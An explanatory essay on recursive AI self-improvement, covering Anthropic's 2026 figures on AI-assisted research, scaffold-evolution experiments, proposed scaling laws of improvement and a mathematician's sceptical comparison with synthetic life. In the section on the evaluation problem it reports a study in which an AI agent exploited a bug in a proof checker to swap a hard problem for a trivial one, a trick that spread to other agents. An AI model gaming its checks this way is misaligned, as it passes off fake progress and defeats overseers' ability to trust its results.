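Other experiments need similar checks. Srikanth and colleagues set four for their research agent: a single run must produce several improvements, every version must have the same budget, the gains must hold on tasks not used in the selection, and the result must compare well with a strong agent built by people. The third check is demanding because, according to *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), several groups have found that a scaffold tuned on one set of tasks keeps only part of its advantage on others.

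### Evidence from inside an AI company

AI companies use AI to help develop AI on a larger scale than laboratory experiments do, with people involved in the process. In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how this works at the company. Jack Clark, one of its founders, says in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI progress will speed up in the coming years.

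The figure that drew most attention comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not quality. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects that this is too high as well. METR later estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. The eightfold, fourfold and twofold figures are compatible because each step from writing code to having a better model includes work that did not speed up.

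A second test is closer to research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude rewrites the program, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

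The comparison between models is informative because they all did the same task, which resembles part of AI research. As Anthropic says in a footnote, the number 52 is not a forecast of how much faster real training will become, because it depends on how much waste the original program contained. On the NanoGPT program, which contestants had already refined heavily, METR's best agent gained only about 1.5%. Companies have also spent years improving their real training code, so the gains available there are probably closer to METR's result than to Anthropic's.

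In a third experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers study this by training the strong model on the weak model's answers, which contain mistakes, and measuring how close it comes to the score it would reach if trained on correct answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, which in this example would mean a score of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would mean 79.4%. They designed every experiment themselves and used about $18,000 of computing.

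The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This last caveat is the most serious for forecasting, because a method that closes the gap only in the small setting raises the score without doing much to improve the next model. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search well when someone has given them a clear score to raise.

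Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Because the first set included only researchers' poor choices, the rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence of progress between models, but little evidence about whether Claude's judgement matches a researcher's.

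None of these figures isolates the effect of AI systems improving AI systems. People and AI built each new Claude together, with more computing power, so the rise from 3 to 52 combines everything that improved during the year. The same is true of SWE-bench, where Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from a few per cent to nearly perfect in two years. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained its 30 points from changes to scaffolding alone, while most of the wider progress came with new models, which it could not change.

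### The evaluation problem

All of these experiments depend on a score that people designed. Ren and colleagues point out that the success of Lenat's Eurisko also depended on people, since a user interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and think self-improvement may stall or degenerate if judgement can't keep up with the proposed changes.

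Suppose an automated laboratory proposes 1,000 changes a day and its reviewers can reliably judge 50. Doubling the number of proposals would only let the laboratory be more selective about which 50 to review. Anthropic has encountered a mild form of this problem, as human review of code has become a bottleneck there. At present, AI can relieve only part of that bottleneck. In a retrospective test, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

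A fixed test can fail in two other ways. Models may reach the maximum score, after which the test can't distinguish a better system from an equal one. The search may also find a flaw in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. In a self-improvement loop, such a trick would count as progress, and the agents that used it would become the parents of the next generation.

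Tests become harder to design once systems surpass people, because there are no expert answers to compare with. Genewein and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to generate tests automatically, for example by having systems compete. Chess programs can play each other at any level, and people can see who won without understanding the moves. But nobody knows how to build a practical contest that measures general intelligence. The other remedy is to use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are hard to exhaust but give slow, noisy feedback.

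*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes the stronger claim that verification determines where self-improvement can happen at all. In its data, how well people could check results in a field still mattered after controlling for the model's ability, but ability no longer mattered significantly after controlling for how well people could check results. The paper recommends building verifiers. If it is right, AI research is a mixed case, because a laboratory can check within hours whether a training program runs faster but may need months to find out whether a new recipe produces a better researcher.

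### What a scaling law of improvement would state

Scaling laws relate a model's errors to the computing and data used in training, so developers can predict how a large model will perform before they train it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* notes that no such laws exist yet for self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues propose recursive improvement scaling laws, which would fill this gap by predicting where a run will level off, with a separate law for each way a system can improve itself.

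The simplest candidate is a rule for how each round's gain compares with the last at equal cost. If the first gain is g and every later gain is a fraction q of the one before, ability levels off at

starting level + g / (1 − q)

as long as q is below 1. If q is 1, ability rises steadily, and if q is above 1, it accelerates.

The SimpleQA result in *RSI-Env* shows why this would take a lot of data. The scores were 82%, 85% and 88%, two equal gains, so q appears to be 1. If the middle score was really 85.5%, the gains were 3.5 and 2.5, q is about 0.71, and the score will level off at about 94%. If it was really 84.5%, the gains were 2.5 and 3.5, and progress is accelerating. A half-point error in one score can therefore change the forecast from a plateau to a take-off. SimpleQA scores also cannot exceed 100%, so even an accelerating system would seem to slow down as it neared that limit. Finding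 a usable law requires many rounds, repeated runs and a scale without a ceiling, such as the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed standard.

It would also need a measure of how good each generation is at making improvements. One could freeze every generation of a self-improving system, give each the same starting program, budget and unseen tasks, and record how much it achieves, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did for two generations. If successive generations cut the computing needed by 10%, 12% and 14%, the system is getting better at improving. If they cut it by 10%, 8% and 6%, it isn't, even though each generation's program is better than the last. Without the same starting program, a better improver may look worse because its predecessors have already made the easy changes.

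Such a law must separate several effects that the growth models combine into one exponent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes four:

- Recursive gain is how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of research.
- Closure describes how far the development process can use that gain without waiting for people, experiments or secure computers. It may fall as the work speeds up and new bottlenecks appear.
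- Frontier hardness is how quickly further improvements become less productive as capability advances.
- Delay is the time before an improvement returns as greater research ability.

The experiments so far cover delay, recursive gain and closure unevenly. The Darwin Gödel Machine had short delays, making 80 agents in two weeks, but only because it never trained a model. *Hyperagents* measured something like recursive gain, in a single transfer between jobs. Anthropic's code-review bottleneck suggests that closure is limited, but doesn't show by how much. A law that fitted the small experiments well could therefore fail in a company, where delays are long and people still make important choices.

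In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the same question with economic models, in which acceleration depends on the product of the strengths of the links around each loop. Suppose a 10% rise in AI ability increases research output by 4%, and that 4% raises ability by a further 6%. Each trip round the loop then returns 60% of the previous gain, and the gains die away, as in a nuclear pile with k at 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September 2026 that present loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also list measurements that AI companies could take and safely publish to make the calculation more precise. Like Reed, they separate skill at AI-research benchmarks from skill at valuable work in general.

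Even a law that fits existing results well might not hold far beyond them. Genewein and colleagues note that ordinary scaling laws have made good predictions for larger models of the same family but have sometimes failed elsewhere. A system that redesigns itself may change so much that it no longer belongs to the family the law was fitted to, and this could happen sooner if the system is better at redesign.

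### The comparison with synthetic life

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve parts of the machinery they use to solve problems. But he thinks they come nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares that goal with the attempt to make living cells from ordinary chemicals. In seventy years, chemists have made many of the components but have not made them sustain one another. Reactions that work alone may fail when other substances are present, and in one experiment on making fats, an added compound sharply cut the yield. Klainerman adds that life at least exists, whereas nobody has seen a system that keeps increasing its own capacity for self-improvement.

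The comparison fits some of the evidence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nearly half of the self-edits left an agent that could no longer edit code, and *RSI-Env* found gains on one test alongside losses on others. Even if each step of AI research worked separately, the steps might not work together.

The comparison with making a living cell fits less well in another respect. A chemist who has made nine tenths of a cell has nothing alive, whereas an AI company already has a complete process that produces better models, with people doing whatever the AI can't. The company can hand over one task at a time without stopping the process. The growth models don't require full autonomy for acceleration either, only that each gain in AI ability speeds up the whole process enough to bring the next one sooner.

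Klainerman also argues that present systems improve against an objective that people supply, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks what objective would have led a machine to invent calculus or quantum mechanics, and expects people to keep supplying the ideas behind major improvements in AI. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity.

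Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through ideas of that size. It gives the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, as an example and says that such ideas come years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. Genewein and colleagues give this some support by attributing most gains in software efficiency to many small changes that add up. They also answer the objection, which Thorstad raises too, that research keeps getting harder. If effective computing keeps growing tenfold a year, as it has recently, a company could match the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law in about 15 months without spending more. This estimate covers only the thinking, and the researchers would still need experiments.

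Anthropic's reply is convincing about the next few years but weaker about a long take-off, because the small changes may depend on the large ideas. Suppose each large idea allows ten doublings of efficiency and a new one comes every five years. Human researchers who take the whole five years to make those doublings average two a year. An automated laboratory might make all ten in six months, but it would then wait four and a half years for the next idea, so its long-run average would still be two a year. Long-run progress would be faster only if the laboratory also produced the large ideas sooner, or if the small changes never ran out.

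Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by cutting an automated laboratory off from newly published work, letting it improve a training recipe for as long as it can, and comparing it with an identical laboratory that still has access. If only the isolated laboratory stalled, much of the apparent self-improvement would be coming from outside research.
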